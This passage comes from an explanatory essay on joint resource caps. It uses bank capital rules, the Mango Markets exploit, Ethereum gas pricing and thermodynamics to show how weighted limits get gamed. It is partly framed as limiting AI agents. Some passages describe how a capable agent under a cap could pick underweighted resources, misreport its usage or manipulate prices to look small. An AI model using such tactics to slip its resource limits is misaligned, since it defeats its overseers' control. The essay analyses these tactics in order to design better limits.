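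In practice, copying uses up a small amount of resources, but this barely changes the result. If making a copy uses up c, then k + c ≥ k + k, so f(k) ≤ f(c), which means the weight of knowledge cannot exceed the weight of the resources used to copy it. A trained AI model that cost 50 million dollars to develop and 10 dollars to copy could count for at most 10 dollars.

Coecke and colleagues prove a related result for resources that behave like quantities, such as food. People can copy such a resource only if they could have made it from nothing. Skills and knowledge do not behave like quantities, so Coecke and colleagues combine levels of proficiency by taking the highest instead of adding them. Under this rule, two equally good experts in arithmetic are no better at it than one.

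An owner can do the same and cap the most sensitive document an agent may read, whatever the number of copies. The owner can also use a flat charge, such as adding 500 dollars to an agent's total if it has the mailing list. This puts knowledge and money under one limit, but the measure is no longer additive. If one agent sends the list to another, the sum of their totals rises by 500 dollars even though neither has given anything up. The owner then has to block the transfer or treat the two agents as one.

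### Exchange rates from a bank

The shop's exchange rates came from a price list. In *The first law of general quantum resource theories*, Sparaciari, del Rio and colleagues (2018) asked where exchange rates come from in physics, which has no such list. In their theory, each resource has its own rules, and an agent may do only what all the rules allow. The agent stores each resource in a separate "battery" and needs another system, which they call a bank, to exchange one resource for another.

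They compare this to changing pounds into euros. A bank pays out euros only in return for pounds, its rate may differ from another bank's, and an ordinary customer's transaction does not noticeably change the rate. In the physics of heat, a large body at a steady temperature plays the role of the bank.

More precisely, a bank must be in a state where nobody can reduce its stock of one resource without increasing its stock of the other. If ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes in the agent's two batteries, then

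ΔW₁ = −(β/α) × ΔW₂

The bank's state determines the positive numbers α and β. On a graph of the bank's possible stocks, they give the slope of the boundary at the point that represents its current stocks.

A trading desk can work in a similar way. Suppose it accepts any trade that keeps the product of its dollars and its GPU-hours constant. With 10,000 dollars and 5,000 hours, its rate is about 2 dollars an hour. If a customer buys 100 hours, the desk has 4,900 left, so its dollars must rise to 10,204 and the customer pays 204 dollars. If both stocks were 100 times as large, the same purchase would cost 200.04 dollars. Similarly, the exchange rate in the theory is exact only for an infinitely large bank.

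For an agent with free access to such a bank, one number is enough. Sparaciari and colleagues prove that the right measure is

αE₁ + βE₂ − γ

where E₁ and E₂ are the amounts of the two resources and γ is a constant that sets the bank's own value to zero. This is a weighted sum, like the total in a joint cap, but its weights come from the bank, and a bank in a different state would give different ones. An owner who sets weights therefore needs to know where the agent can trade as well as what it holds.

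The proof relies on the strong assumptions that conversions are reversible in bulk, which they are not in ordinary markets, and that the amounts of each resource add up exactly across separate systems. Entanglement, a quantum link between particles, does not generally satisfy the second assumption.

Sometimes no bank can exist. If anyone can freely prepare a system that contains neither resource, the bank must also contain neither, since an agent could otherwise take a resource from it without giving anything up. An empty bank cannot exchange one resource for the other. If the bank holds only one of the two resources, an agent can obtain that resource by giving up the other, but cannot make the reverse exchange.

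### Which resources need separate limits

One limit can cover both the shop's dollars and its GPU-hours if the owner accepts an error about as large as the gap between the buying and selling prices. If that gap is too wide, the owner needs a limit for each extreme weight. A verified identity needs a rule about which agents may use it, and a secret recipe needs a rule about which agents may see it, because no weight in an additive total can impose either restriction.

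Resources that an agent can neither exchange nor substitute for one another also need separate limits, because there is no conversion rate from which to derive their weights in a single total. The usual objection that separate limits are rigid has little force here, because the agent could not trade these resources anyway.

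## Bank capital rules as a joint limit with fixed weights

Bank regulators enforce the largest joint cap in use. They multiply each of a bank's assets by a fixed weight, add up the results and limit the total to a multiple of the bank's own funds. Banks have had almost 40 years to look for ways around this limit.

### What the weights do

A bank pays for its loans and bonds partly with borrowed money, including customers' deposits, and partly with its own funds, which come from shareholders and past profits. Regulators call the bank's own funds capital. If a bank has $100 of loans, $92 of deposits and $8 of capital, it can lose $8 before it owes more than it owns.

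Most countries follow standards from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and regulators. As Nielsen explains in *The Effect of Stricter Capital Regulation*, the standards give riskier assets higher weights. Under the first version, Basel I (1988), a bank's capital K had to be at least 8 percent of its weighted total. If Aᵢ is the amount of asset i and wᵢ its weight, then

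w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + … ≤ K/0.08 = 12.5K

A bank with $8 billion of capital can therefore have a weighted total of $100 billion. How much it can actually own depends on what it buys:

| Asset | Basel I weight | Most that $8 billion of capital supports |
|---|---|---|
| Loans to companies | 100% | $100 billion |
| Home mortgages | 50% | $200 billion |
| Loans to other banks | 20% | $500 billion |
| Bonds of rich countries' governments | 0% | No limit |

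Suppose the bank has $40 billion of company loans, $80 billion of mortgages, $100 billion of loans to other banks and $50 billion of government bonds. Its weighted total is 40 + 40 + 20 + 0 = 100, exactly at the cap, but it owns $270 billion of assets. A 3 percent fall in their value would wipe out its capital. A bank with only company loans could survive a fall of almost 8 percent.

These weights are meant to reflect likely losses, so they would fail the test that no trade can raise the weighted total. A bank that sells $100 of government bonds and buys $100 of company loans raises its weighted total from $0 to $100. Regulators therefore have to keep checking the total.

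### Riskier assets at the same weight

The simplest way for a bank to get around the cap is to buy the riskiest assets among those with the same weight. Suppose a bank has $200 billion of mortgages, and safe borrowers pay 4 percent interest while risky ones pay 6 percent. Switching from safe to risky borrowers raises its income from $8 billion to $12 billion a year and leaves its weighted total unchanged. If a recession cuts the value of safe mortgages by 1 percent and of risky ones by 5 percent, the switch raises the bank's loss from $2 billion to $10 billion, which is more than its capital.

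Duchin and Sosyura (2014), in *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios*, found this pattern among US banks that applied for government investment during the financial crisis. They compared how approved and refused banks changed after the government's decision, using data on individual mortgages and company loans to control for the volume and quality of credit demand. The approved banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities, mostly within the same asset class. Their capital ratios improved while their risk of default rose.

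Sosyura notes in *Bailed-out banks issued riskier loans* (2011) that a bank could also have taken more risk by lending more, but that this would have lowered its capital ratio. The banks may also have taken more risk because they expected another rescue, so the study is better evidence of how they took the extra risk than of why.

### Assets outside the count

Banks can also move assets to companies that the cap does not cover. *Securitization without risk transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2013) studies conduits, companies that banks set up to buy loans and securities. A typical conduit bought assets that would take three to five years to pay off and financed them with commercial paper, which is debt that was due within about 30 days. When the paper came due, the conduit sold new paper to repay it.

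Investors accepted this arrangement because the bank guaranteed the paper. If the bank promised to pay whatever happened to the assets, regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned them. If the promise lapsed once the assets were in default, regulators treated it as a "liquidity guarantee" and required at most a tenth as much. But banks defined default by slow-moving measures, such as the share of borrowers behind on payments, so the paper almost always came due before the promise lapsed. A bank could keep nearly all the risk of $100 billion of company loans with $0.8 billion of capital instead of $8 billion.

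Acharya and colleagues assembled data on every conduit from 2001 to 2009. The amount of paper stopped growing in 2001, when US regulators considered raising the requirement, and grew rapidly again after they made the exemption permanent in July 2004. It doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007. Banks with little capital relative to their total assets used liquidity guarantees more. Banks in Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the reduced requirement, sponsored no conduits. Together these findings are strong evidence that the capital rules drove the growth, though the timing alone could be a coincidence.

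In August 2007, investors began refusing to buy new paper, and by December the amount outstanding had fallen by more than a third. The banks had to honour their guarantees. Only 2.5 percent of the paper had defaulted by the end of 2008, so outside investors lost little. If the assets lost 5 to 15 percent of their value, the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion.

### Buying a lower weight

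A bank can lower the weight of loans it keeps on its books by buying a credit default swap, a contract in which the seller covers losses if borrowers default. Basel I let the bank then use the seller's weight instead of the borrower's. The American insurer AIG sold such swaps through Banque AIG, a bank it owned in Europe, so a company loan's weight could fall from 100 to 20 percent. A bank with $10 billion of these loans then needed $160 million of capital instead of $800 million.

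An AIG memo, Habayeb's *Regulatory Capital Transactions*, described the swaps' main purpose as helping banks meet capital requirements. At the end of 2007, the swaps covered $230 billion of company loans and $149 billion of European mortgages. At Basel I's weights, this protection would cut the capital required from about $24 billion to about $6 billion. AIG expected banks to end the swaps once they no longer reduced required capital, and noted one exception in 2008, a $1.6 billion swap.

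The risk had moved to a seller whose own exposure was growing fast. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which supervised AIG, reported in its *Targeted Review of AIG* (2007) that the company's swaps on the safest layers of debt had grown from $360.9 billion to $467.4 billion in a year. It considered the swaps low-risk because the pools of loans were diversified and other investors would absorb the first losses. About a year and a half later, the US government had to rescue AIG. The government provided about $130 billion and committed up to $182 billion, according to the *AIG Statement Summary* (2010).

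AIG's heaviest swap losses came from contracts on securities backed by US mortgages. Its capital-relief swaps performed far better, but if AIG had failed, the banks that bought them would have lost their protection and needed up to $18 billion more capital during a crisis.

### Letting banks estimate the weights

Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to make the weights more accurate. Large banks could calculate them with their own models, which estimated, among other things, the probability that each borrower would default within a year. Smaller banks mostly kept the standard weights.

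*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the gradual introduction of these models to test whether banks reported honestly. German supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time. A company might therefore have loans from two banks when only one bank's estimate affected that bank's capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the company would default that year.

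For the same company in the same year, estimates of default probability that affected capital were 22 to 29 percent lower than those that did not. At the median default probability of 0.38 percent, this cut the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. If regulators had used actual default rates, the banks in the study would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent. The gap was larger at banks that were short of capital, and larger still where banks could estimate more of the inputs.

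Honest mistakes do not explain this well. The banks charged interest rates on these loans at least as high as on the others, so their loan officers seem to have known about the risk. The underestimation was concentrated in new loans, rather than coming from lower estimates for existing customers when a model came into use. Banks that adopted the models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to banks that did not, and most of the increase went to companies with low reported risk, where the underestimation was worst.

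### Exposure without ownership

Derivatives let an actor gain or lose from an asset without owning it. Through its swaps, AIG took on the risk of hundreds of billions of dollars of loans without buying any. The investment firm Archegos used another kind, the total return swap, in which a bank buys shares and passes all gains and losses on to its client. The client pays a fee and puts up some cash as security.

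Under US rules, a broker can lend an investor at most half the price of newly bought shares, so $50 of the investor's own money buys at most $100 of shares. The rule did not cover these swaps, and Credit Suisse let Archegos put up about 7.5 percent on average, so $50 supported about $667 of shares. At its peak in March 2021, Archegos had about $36 billion of its own and exposure to about $160 billion of shares. When several of the shares fell, it could not pay its banks, which lost more than $10 billion, including $5.5 billion at Credit Suisse.

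Archegos was not a bank, so capital rules did not limit it directly, but the same problem arises for any cap that counts what an actor owns. Counting the full value of the shares behind each swap would solve this, but would also penalise contracts that cancel out a risk. A firm that owns $100 million of shares and has a swap that pays out if they fall would be counted as holding $200 million, although it bears almost no risk. A regulator has to decide which contracts offset each other, and banks will argue that as many as possible do.

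### Adding a limit without weights

After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee added a second cap, the leverage ratio, which ignores the weights. It requires a bank to have capital equal to at least 3 percent of the total of everything it owns and many of its guarantees and derivatives. A bank with $8 billion of capital is therefore limited to a total of about $267 billion. The mixed bank in the earlier example, with $270 billion, would have to shrink slightly. Banks could also no longer buy government bonds without limit.

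Weighted and unweighted caps distort a bank's choices in opposite directions. *On Regulation and Excess Reserves* (Miller and Hoarty, 2020) uses a simple model to show that higher weighted requirements push banks from loans towards government bonds and deposits at the central bank, while higher unweighted requirements do not. Its evidence from large US banks is consistent with the model, although new rules on holding easily sold assets took effect in the same period. The Mercatus Center's *Did Basel III Regulations Dampen Lending at Large Banks?* adds that most of the relative fall in lending was in loans with the highest weight.

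A leverage limit instead makes safe assets unattractive. Suppose a bank is at its $267 billion leverage limit but has room under the weighted cap. If government bonds pay 4 percent and company loans pay 7 percent, replacing $1 billion of bonds with loans earns another $30 million a year before losses, and the leverage limit requires no more capital.

With both caps in force, a bank can't take either strategy very far. If it holds only company loans and government bonds, it can have at most $100 billion of loans and $267 billion of the two combined. Similarly, a pair of limits fitted the online shop's trades better than any single limit could.

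US regulators relaxed the leverage limit for the largest banks in late 2025 because they feared it discouraged banks from holding and trading government bonds. In October 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said banks were using the extra room to hold more of these bonds (Campbell 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). This is what the theory predicts, but Bowman supported the change, so her statement is hardly an independent test.

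Small US banks can choose to meet only the leverage limit. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Regulatory Changes to Bank Capital Requirements* describes a proposal to lower their minimum capital from 9 to 8 percent of total assets. Regulators finalised the change in April 2026. The new minimum is still far above the Basel minimum of 3 percent, and it has to be, because no weighted cap limits these banks' risk.

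### The rules in 2026

In March 2026, US regulators proposed to loosen the weighted cap. Under the plan that RegAlert summarises in *Regulatory Capital Rules* (2026), the weight on company loans would fall from 100 to 95 percent, so the same capital would support about 5 percent more of these loans. Mortgages would get finer weights. A companion proposal, which RegAlert explains in *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026), would stop the largest banks from using their own models for credit risk and so remove the discretion that Behn and colleagues studied.

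The package would reduce the largest banks' capital requirements by 2.4 percent overall, according to Roundtable Weekly's *Federal Regulators Release Revised Basel III Endgame Proposal* (2026). A 2023 version would have raised requirements by 16 percent for the banks it covered, according to EconoTimes's *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). The Federal Reserve has scheduled a vote for 10 December on the final rules, Gayed (2026) reports in *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*.

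Gayed also describes a stricter rule for midsize banks, which would have to subtract from their capital any paper losses on bonds they are prepared to sell. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, held mostly government-backed bonds with weights of 0 or 20 percent. It still had large paper losses, because the weights reflect the risk of default and not the effect of rising interest rates. The bonds it was prepared to sell had lost about $2.5 billion in value. The bonds it meant to keep until they matured, which the new rule would not cover, had lost $15 billion, almost as much as the bank's entire capital of $16 billion.

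Other countries still allow banks to use their own models for many loans, but the latest Basel standards set a floor. Once it takes full effect, a bank's modelled total must be at least 72.5 percent of the total under the standard weights. The European Union began phasing in the floor in 2025. The floor stops extreme underreporting, but it could still allow gaps as large as those Behn and colleagues found.

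Banks can also lower weights with a newer method, the synthetic risk transfer, in which a bank keeps a group of loans but pays investors to bear the first losses. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of company loans, which need $80 million of capital. If investors agree to cover the first $125 million of losses, the weight on the remaining $875 million falls to 20 percent, and the bank needs only $14 million of capital.

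Unlike AIG, the investors usually hand over the money in advance, so the bank does not have to trust them to pay. The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that banks had used these deals on more than $1.1 trillion of assets since 2016. Regulators are worried because some of the investors borrow from banks. If a fund borrows $60 million from a bank to cover that $125 million, part of the risk returns to the banking system, because a loss of the full amount could leave the lender unpaid. Public data do not show how common this is.

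### Safer banks and other lenders

Banks are probably safer than they would be without the cap. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, 22 large banks lost about $550 billion in a hypothetical severe recession, and all stayed above their minimum capital. That result depends on the Fed's models and on the kind of recession it assumed. Spain and Portugal provide a more direct test of one rule, since banks there built no conduits when conduits saved no capital. But Spain's banks needed a rescue in 2012, after heavy losses on ordinary property loans that the rules did count.

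Weights can also reduce risk in wasteful ways. *Bank Risk Taking and Monetary Policy Transmission* found that new capital rules in China led banks to reduce risk by lending more to state-owned companies with government guarantees and low productivity.

Some risk has moved to lenders that the cap does not cover. Banks made about 60 percent of US mortgages in 2008 and about 35 percent in 2023. Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* blames the capital rules for this shift to less regulated firms, and Wiener (2026), in *New Basel endgame rules will make banks competitive in mortgages again*, expects lower weights to bring banks back. Both probably overstate the effect of capital rules, because online lenders also had better technology and banks faced lawsuits over their old mortgages.

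The cap can still protect depositors when lending moves outside banks. If a mortgage company fails and only its shareholders lose money, depositors are safer than if a bank had made the loans. This protection is weaker when banks finance the company, and by 2025 US banks had lent more than $1 trillion to financial firms outside the banking system. With conduits, the banks had guaranteed nearly everything, so moving the assets made depositors no safer.

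### When the weights are wrong

Suppose one unit of asset i brings its owner a gain gᵢ, can do harm hᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the joint cap is C. An owner that cares only about gain will buy as much as it can of the asset with the highest gᵢ/wᵢ. The harm can then reach C × hᵢ/wᵢ for that asset. Whatever the owner buys,

total harm ≤ C × the largest hᵢ/wᵢ

The cap therefore still limits harm, but only as tightly as the most underweighted asset allows. With a cap of $100 billion, company loans that lose 8 percent in a recession can cost the bank $8 billion. Risky mortgages that lose 5 percent can cost it $10 billion, because their weight of 50 percent lets it hold $200 billion of them. Raising that weight to 62.5 percent would reduce the loss to $8 billion. If an asset that can do harm has zero weight, the cap does not limit that harm, which is the strongest argument for adding an unweighted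 limit.

Weights that are right on average are not good enough, because banks don't choose assets at random. Assets with high returns for their weight are often riskier than the weight implies, so a bank looking for profit tends to choose the assets whose weights are too low. Similarly, an AI agent under a joint cap that counted every GPU-hour equally would rent B300s, which cost eight times as much per hour as A100s in 2026 because they do far more computing. The agent's owner could count arithmetic operations instead, but should measure them at the data centre rather than rely on the agent's figures.

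Behn and colleagues found that interest rates predicted defaults better than the probabilities that banks reported. When an actor has a reason to understate a weight, the prices it pays or charges may be a better guide than the weight it reports.

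## Market prices as the weights of a joint limit

The simplest way to choose the weights of a joint cap is to use market prices. If pᵢ is the price of resource i, xᵢ the amount an actor holds and C the cap, then

p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … − debts ≤ C

A joint limit that weights resources by their market prices and subtracts debts is a cap on net worth. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns has proposed such a cap for people, at about 10 million euros each. It may suit a rule against extreme wealth, but it is a poor limit on what an actor can do, because borrowing adds to the assets an actor controls without raising its net worth. Someone who has $1 million and borrows $9 million controls $10 million of assets but still has a net worth of $1 million. A regulator worried about capability should cap total assets, without subtracting debts.

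### What prices do well

A hundred resources have 4,950 exchange rates between pairs. A regulator who set each rate separately would almost certainly let someone profit by exchanging one resource for others in turn and then back for the first. Using dollar prices avoids this, because a hundred prices determine all 4,950 rates and keep them consistent with each other.

Traders also keep the prices close to the rates at which people can actually convert resources. The invented shop rented a GPU-hour for $2 and used it to produce text worth $2.40. Other firms can do the same, and as they do, they bid up rents and push down the price of text until little profit is left. This arbitrage corrects the weights of a price-based cap without any work by the regulator, whereas an error in a bank regulator's risk weights lasts until the regulator changes them.

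Prices pass the test for a joint cap if an actor buys and sells at the same price. But the total counted against the cap also rises when prices do. When B200 rents rose 28 percent, a firm with $1 million of contracts for B200 time could have exceeded a $1.2 million cap without buying anything.

### A borrower who moved the price

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange that let customers borrow against their accounts, which its software valued at current market prices. On 11 October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg took advantage of this. The SEC's *Complaint* (2023), filed by the main US securities regulator, describes the steps:

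1. Eisenberg put about 5 million USDC, a token worth about a dollar, into each of two anonymous accounts.
2. The second account sold the first a contract on 488 million MNGO, Mango's own token, at 3.82 cents each. For every cent that MNGO rose, the first account would gain $4.88 million and the second would lose the same amount.
3. Over about 20 minutes, Eisenberg bought more than 4.5 million MNGO, mostly on the three outside exchanges from which Mango took its price.
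4. The contract's price on Mango rose to as much as 54 cents. At that price, the first account had gained 488.3 million × (0.54 − 0.0382), or $245 million.
5. Eisenberg borrowed against the gain and withdrew about $116 million. All users' assets on the platform came to only about $104 million.

The tokens Eisenberg bought were about 1 percent of the 500 million in circulation. Even at the day's highest price of 91 cents, 4.5 million of them would have cost only $4.1 million.

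The two accounts together were worth $10 million at every price of MNGO, because one lost whatever the other gained. But Mango's software valued them separately, and it could not collect a $245 million loss from an account holding $5 million. After Eisenberg stopped buying, the contract fell to about 2 cents, turning the first account's gain into an $8.9 million loss. Eisenberg later returned about $67 million and kept about $47 million, according to the CFTC (2023), which regulates US derivatives markets.

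Unlike a borrower, which wants its holdings to look large, an actor under a cap wants them to look small. It would push the price down, perhaps by selling a few tokens cheaply just before the regulator checks. A holding of 488 million MNGO is worth $264 million at 54 cents and $18.7 million at 3.82 cents. In a market this thin, moving the price may cost far less than giving up the tokens.

The courts have not settled whether Eisenberg's trades were a crime. A jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation in 2024, but in 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian vacated the commodities convictions, because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district, and acquitted him of wire fraud. Mango had no terms of service, and its software had measured the collateral itself, so in the judge's view Eisenberg had said nothing untrue. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter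 Avraham Eisenberg* describes the government's reply, filed that December, in which prosecutors argued that the word "borrow" implies an intention to repay and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest.

In November 2026, another judge, Jessica Clarke, acquitted two brothers who had made about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting automated traders. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that Clarke compared the case to Eisenberg's and found no misrepresentation that could support a fraud charge. Toon still describes the Eisenberg charges as overturned.

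The rules for a price-based cap should therefore prohibit moving a price to change the measured total. This would be hard to enforce, because any large actor moves prices when it trades, and the regulator would have to show why the actor traded.

### Resources without a price

Many resources, such as a secret manufacturing method, a team that works well together or an unreleased AI model, never come up for sale and so have no market price. Company accounts often leave them out too. Under the usual rules, a firm that spends $50 million on research records a cost and no asset. If a competitor then buys the firm, the competitor's accounts do show the resulting technology, at an estimated value.

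A cap based on prices therefore gives an actor a reason to make things instead of buying them. The regulator could count what the actor spent making them, but failed research costs as much as successful research, and a method that cost $50 million to develop may be worth $5 billion.

### The last unit and the whole holding

A market price is what one more unit would sell for, so it can be a poor guide to the value of a large holding. Suppose the shop sells 10,000 GPU-hours and the price falls steadily from $2 to $1 during the sale. The shop receives $15,000, although the hours counted as $20,000 at the opening price.

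Prices can also understate the power of a large holding. If a company has 1,000 shares at $100 each, the 501st share adds only $100 to its holder's total, but it lets the holder appoint the board. A fixed weight per share can't represent that jump in control. Buyers of whole companies often pay 20 to 40 percent above the market price for such control.

Prices also depend on what other people would pay, not on what the holder can do. Suppose an agent under a $1,000 cap rents H100s at $2.74 an hour, and its software gets twice as much out of each chip as anyone else's. It can afford 365 hours and gets as much done as others would in 730. A capable agent will also spend its allowance on whatever resources give it the most for their price, much as banks choose assets whose risk weights are too low. A price-based cap is therefore loosest for the most capable actors. This seems a more serious fault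 than manipulation, because the regulator can't fix it by measuring prices better.

### The Cambridge capital controversy

Economists argued from the 1950s to the 1970s about whether anyone can add up machines, vehicles and buildings into a single quantity of capital. The dispute was between economists at the University of Cambridge in England and at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Standard theory described a country's output as

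Q = f(K, L)

where K is capital and L is labour. In the simplest version, the interest rate equals the extra output from one more unit of K.

Joan Robinson, on the English side, objected in the 1950s that nobody told students what units K was in. *Whatever Happened to the Cambridge Capital Theory Controversies?* (Cohen and Harcourt, 2003) opens with her description of the production function, the formula above, as "a powerful instrument of miseducation".

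The natural unit is money, but the value of a machine depends on the interest rate. A machine that earns y dollars a year for n years is worth

V = y/(1 + r) + y/(1 + r)² + … + y/(1 + r)ⁿ

where r is the interest rate. For two machines, this gives:

| Machine | Value at 2% interest | Value at 8% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Earns $100 a year for 20 years | $1,635 | $982 |
| Earns $250 a year for 5 years | $1,178 | $998 |

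The first machine is worth much more than the second at an interest rate of 2 percent and slightly less at 8 percent, although neither machine has changed. A theory that uses the total value of capital to explain the interest rate is therefore circular, because the total can't be calculated without the interest rate.

A second problem came to be called reswitching. In 1966, Paul Samuelson of MIT gave an example with two ways of making the same champagne. Method A takes 7 units of labour two periods before the sale. Method B takes 2 units three periods before and 6 units one period before. If a unit of labour costs $1, the costs with interest are

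A: 7(1 + r)²

B: 2(1 + r)³ + 6(1 + r)

Method A is cheaper when the interest rate is below 50 percent per period, B is cheaper between 50 and 100 percent, and A is cheaper again above 100 percent. If one method simply used more capital than the other, producers should abandon it as interest rises and not return to it at higher rates. Samuelson conceded that this simple account fails in general, though the rates in the example are very high.

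Mainstream economists replied that theory does not need a total for capital if it treats every machine as a separate good. *The Cambridge-Cambridge Controversy in the Theory of Capital* (1974), a review from the American side, counted the dispute among economics' "so-called controversies". Cohen and Harcourt consider the underlying issues unresolved. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *What Even Famous Mainstream Economists Miss About the Cambridge Capital Controversies* describes how the argument revived over Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which measures capital at market prices. By that measure, a country's capital grows when houses become more expensive, even if nobody builds new ones.

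The circularity does little harm to a cap, which can take the day's prices as given because it does not have to explain interest rates. The larger problem is that the total is unstable. Under a $10,000 cap, an actor could hold six of the 20-year machines at 2 percent interest and ten at 8 percent, so a rise in interest rates would raise the physical limit by two thirds without any decision by the regulator. The mainstream reply does not solve this problem, because it offers a list of separate goods rather than a joint cap.

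### Ethereum's gas

Ethereum is a network of computers that all run the same programs and keep the same records. Since 2015, it has used a joint cap on computation, storage and bandwidth to prevent overload. It measures all three in a single unit called gas. Every instruction uses a fixed amount of gas, and each block, a batch of transactions processed together, has a gas limit. *Gas Fees on the Ethereum Blockchain* (2024) gives the example of a transaction that uses x units of gas for storage and y for computation. If the user offers a priority fee of z per unit, the total priority fee is (x + y)z.

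The market sets the price of a unit of gas, but the developers set how much gas each instruction uses. In 2016, some of these weights were badly wrong. Looking up the size of another program's code used only 20 gas, although a computer might have to read its disk to do it. Attackers made about 50,000 of these lookups per block, using only a million gas. Some blocks took 20 to 60 seconds to process, while the network was supposed to produce one about every 15 seconds.

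That October, the developers raised the weight from 20 to 700. The same 50,000 lookups would then have used 35 million gas, several times what a block allowed. Attackers exploited another instruction whose weight was too low to create about 19 million empty accounts that every computer had to store, and the developers had to change the rules again to let the network delete them. By 2021, the first lookup of a program in a transaction used 2,600 gas, 130 times the original weight. Arbitrage could not correct these errors because nobody trades disk reads for computation outside the network.

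Even when the weights are accurate, all the resources share one price. *Dynamic Pricing for Non-fungible Resources* (2022) points out that a surge in demand for computation therefore raises the cost of transactions that use almost nothing but bandwidth, even if bandwidth is plentiful. In 2024, Ethereum began to price one kind of data separately. *More Meters or More Prices?* (Wu, Leonardos and colleagues, 2026) examines plans to go further. The next upgrade would count new storage separately but keep a single fee, based on whichever count was more congested. A later proposal would set a separate fee and target for each of computation, data and storage.

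Their simplest example has two resources, computation and storage, each with a target of 2 units of gas per block. Demand for storage is more sensitive to price. At a shared fee of 1, storage reaches its target but computation reaches only half of its target. At a shared fee of 1/16, computation reaches its target but storage far exceeds its target. With separate fees of 1 for storage and 1/16 for computation, both reach their targets.

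Wu and colleagues then simulated both designs, estimating demand from how users responded when Ethereum raised its block capacity in 2025. Separate fees allowed 4 to 34 percent more computation at similarly low congestion, and storage grew at close to the intended rate. But the capacity increases changed the prices of all the resources together, so Wu and colleagues could not estimate how far users would replace one resource with another, and assumed that they would not. The results are therefore good evidence that a single price wastes capacity, but little evidence about whether separate prices work when users can substitute between resources.

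Separate fees also use prices differently from a net-worth cap. The designers choose a target for each resource, and each price adjusts until use matches the target. This protects the network as a whole but does not limit any one user, since a rich user can outbid everyone else.

### Averages, outsiders and safety margins

Averaging prices over time is one defence against manipulation. If MNGO had stayed at 54 cents for half an hour and at 3.82 cents for the rest of the day, its 24-hour average would have been 4.87 cents. At that price, Eisenberg's first account would have gained $5.1 million, barely more than the $5 million in the account he abandoned, instead of $245 million. The cost of the purchases would probably have made the scheme unprofitable.

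However, an average lags behind real price changes. If a price rises steadily by 28 percent over six months, the six-month average ends 11 percent below the current price, so an actor could hold more than the cap is meant to allow. A shorter average follows the market more closely but is cheaper to manipulate. Averaging also does not account for unpriced resources or unusually capable users.

Another defence is to take prices from outside sources. Mango already did this, but Eisenberg could trade on the outside exchanges too. Professional appraisers would be harder to manipulate and could value things that nobody sells, but they are slow and expensive, and a persuasive actor might influence them. If a regulator fixes the prices instead, arbitrage no longer corrects them, and errors can last until someone exploits them, as happened on Ethereum.

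In the 1960s, the economist Arnold Harberger suggested a way to make owners value their property honestly. They declare a price, pay tax on it and must sell to anyone who offers that much. If declared prices counted toward a cap, an owner who declared too little would risk having to sell the asset for less than it was worth. But the owner would give up secure possession of things it needs, and would run little risk by undervaluing a resource that nobody else can use as well. The method also wouldn't work for knowledge, because the seller still has it after the sale.

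The regulator can also add a safety margin by counting capped holdings at more than their market price, just as a cautious lender counts collateral at less. MNGO's price on Mango rose 14-fold. To withstand an equally large fall, a cap would have to count each dollar of such a token as $14. An agent with a $1,000 cap could then hold only $71 worth, even if it had no intention of manipulating prices. For heavily traded resources such as GPU-hours, a margin of perhaps 20 or 30 percent might be enough. A margin does not help with a resource that has no price, because the resource would still count as zero.

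For thinly traded assets, a separate limit on quantity is probably better than a large margin. Eisenberg's contract covered 98 percent of the MNGO in circulation, and a limit of 1 percent would have reduced the $245 million gain to about $2.5 million. With such a limit, an actor who holds less of other resources can no longer use the spare room under the cap to hold more of that asset. The limit also has to apply to all of an actor's accounts combined. Mango could not have done this because it did not know that one person controlled both accounts.

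## Free energy as a common physical measure

A regulator who distrusts market prices could measure every resource in units of energy instead. A trader can raise a token's price 14-fold in 20 minutes, but trading doesn't change how much work a kilowatt-hour can do. The natural quantity to cap is free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do work, such as lifting a weight or running a chip.

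### Why free energy cannot rise by itself

The definition is

F = U − TS

U is the energy inside the system, and T is the temperature of its surroundings in kelvins. S is the system's entropy, which measures how many microscopic arrangements it could be in, given what an observer knows about it.

Suppose the system absorbs heat Q from its surroundings and does work W.

1. Energy is conserved, so ΔU = Q − W.
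2. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall. The surroundings lose Q/T of entropy, so the system must gain at least that much, which means Q ≤ TΔS.
3. Therefore W = Q − ΔU ≤ TΔS − ΔU = −ΔF.

A system can do no more work than the amount by which its free energy falls. Free energy is therefore a monotone, meaning that it cannot rise unless something outside does work on the system.

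A system's free energy can be much smaller than its energy. In a room at 20°C, 14 litres of water at 80°C hold about 1 kilowatt-hour more energy than the same water at room temperature. An ideal engine could get only 0.09 kilowatt-hours of work from the hot water, while a battery storing 1 kilowatt-hour could deliver nearly all of it as work.

### One particle in a box

Information also counts as free energy. In 1867, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a demon that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so gets work out of heat for nothing. Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single particle in 1929. *Eclectic Notes on Uncertainty, Information, and Classical Dynamics* (2024) describes the device as a cylinder with a piston at each end, in surroundings at temperature T:

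1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the cylinder, which traps the particle on one side.
2. It looks where the particle is and records the answer, which takes one bit of memory.
3. If the particle is on the left, it pushes the right piston in as far as the partition. This takes no work, because that half is empty. It then removes the partition.
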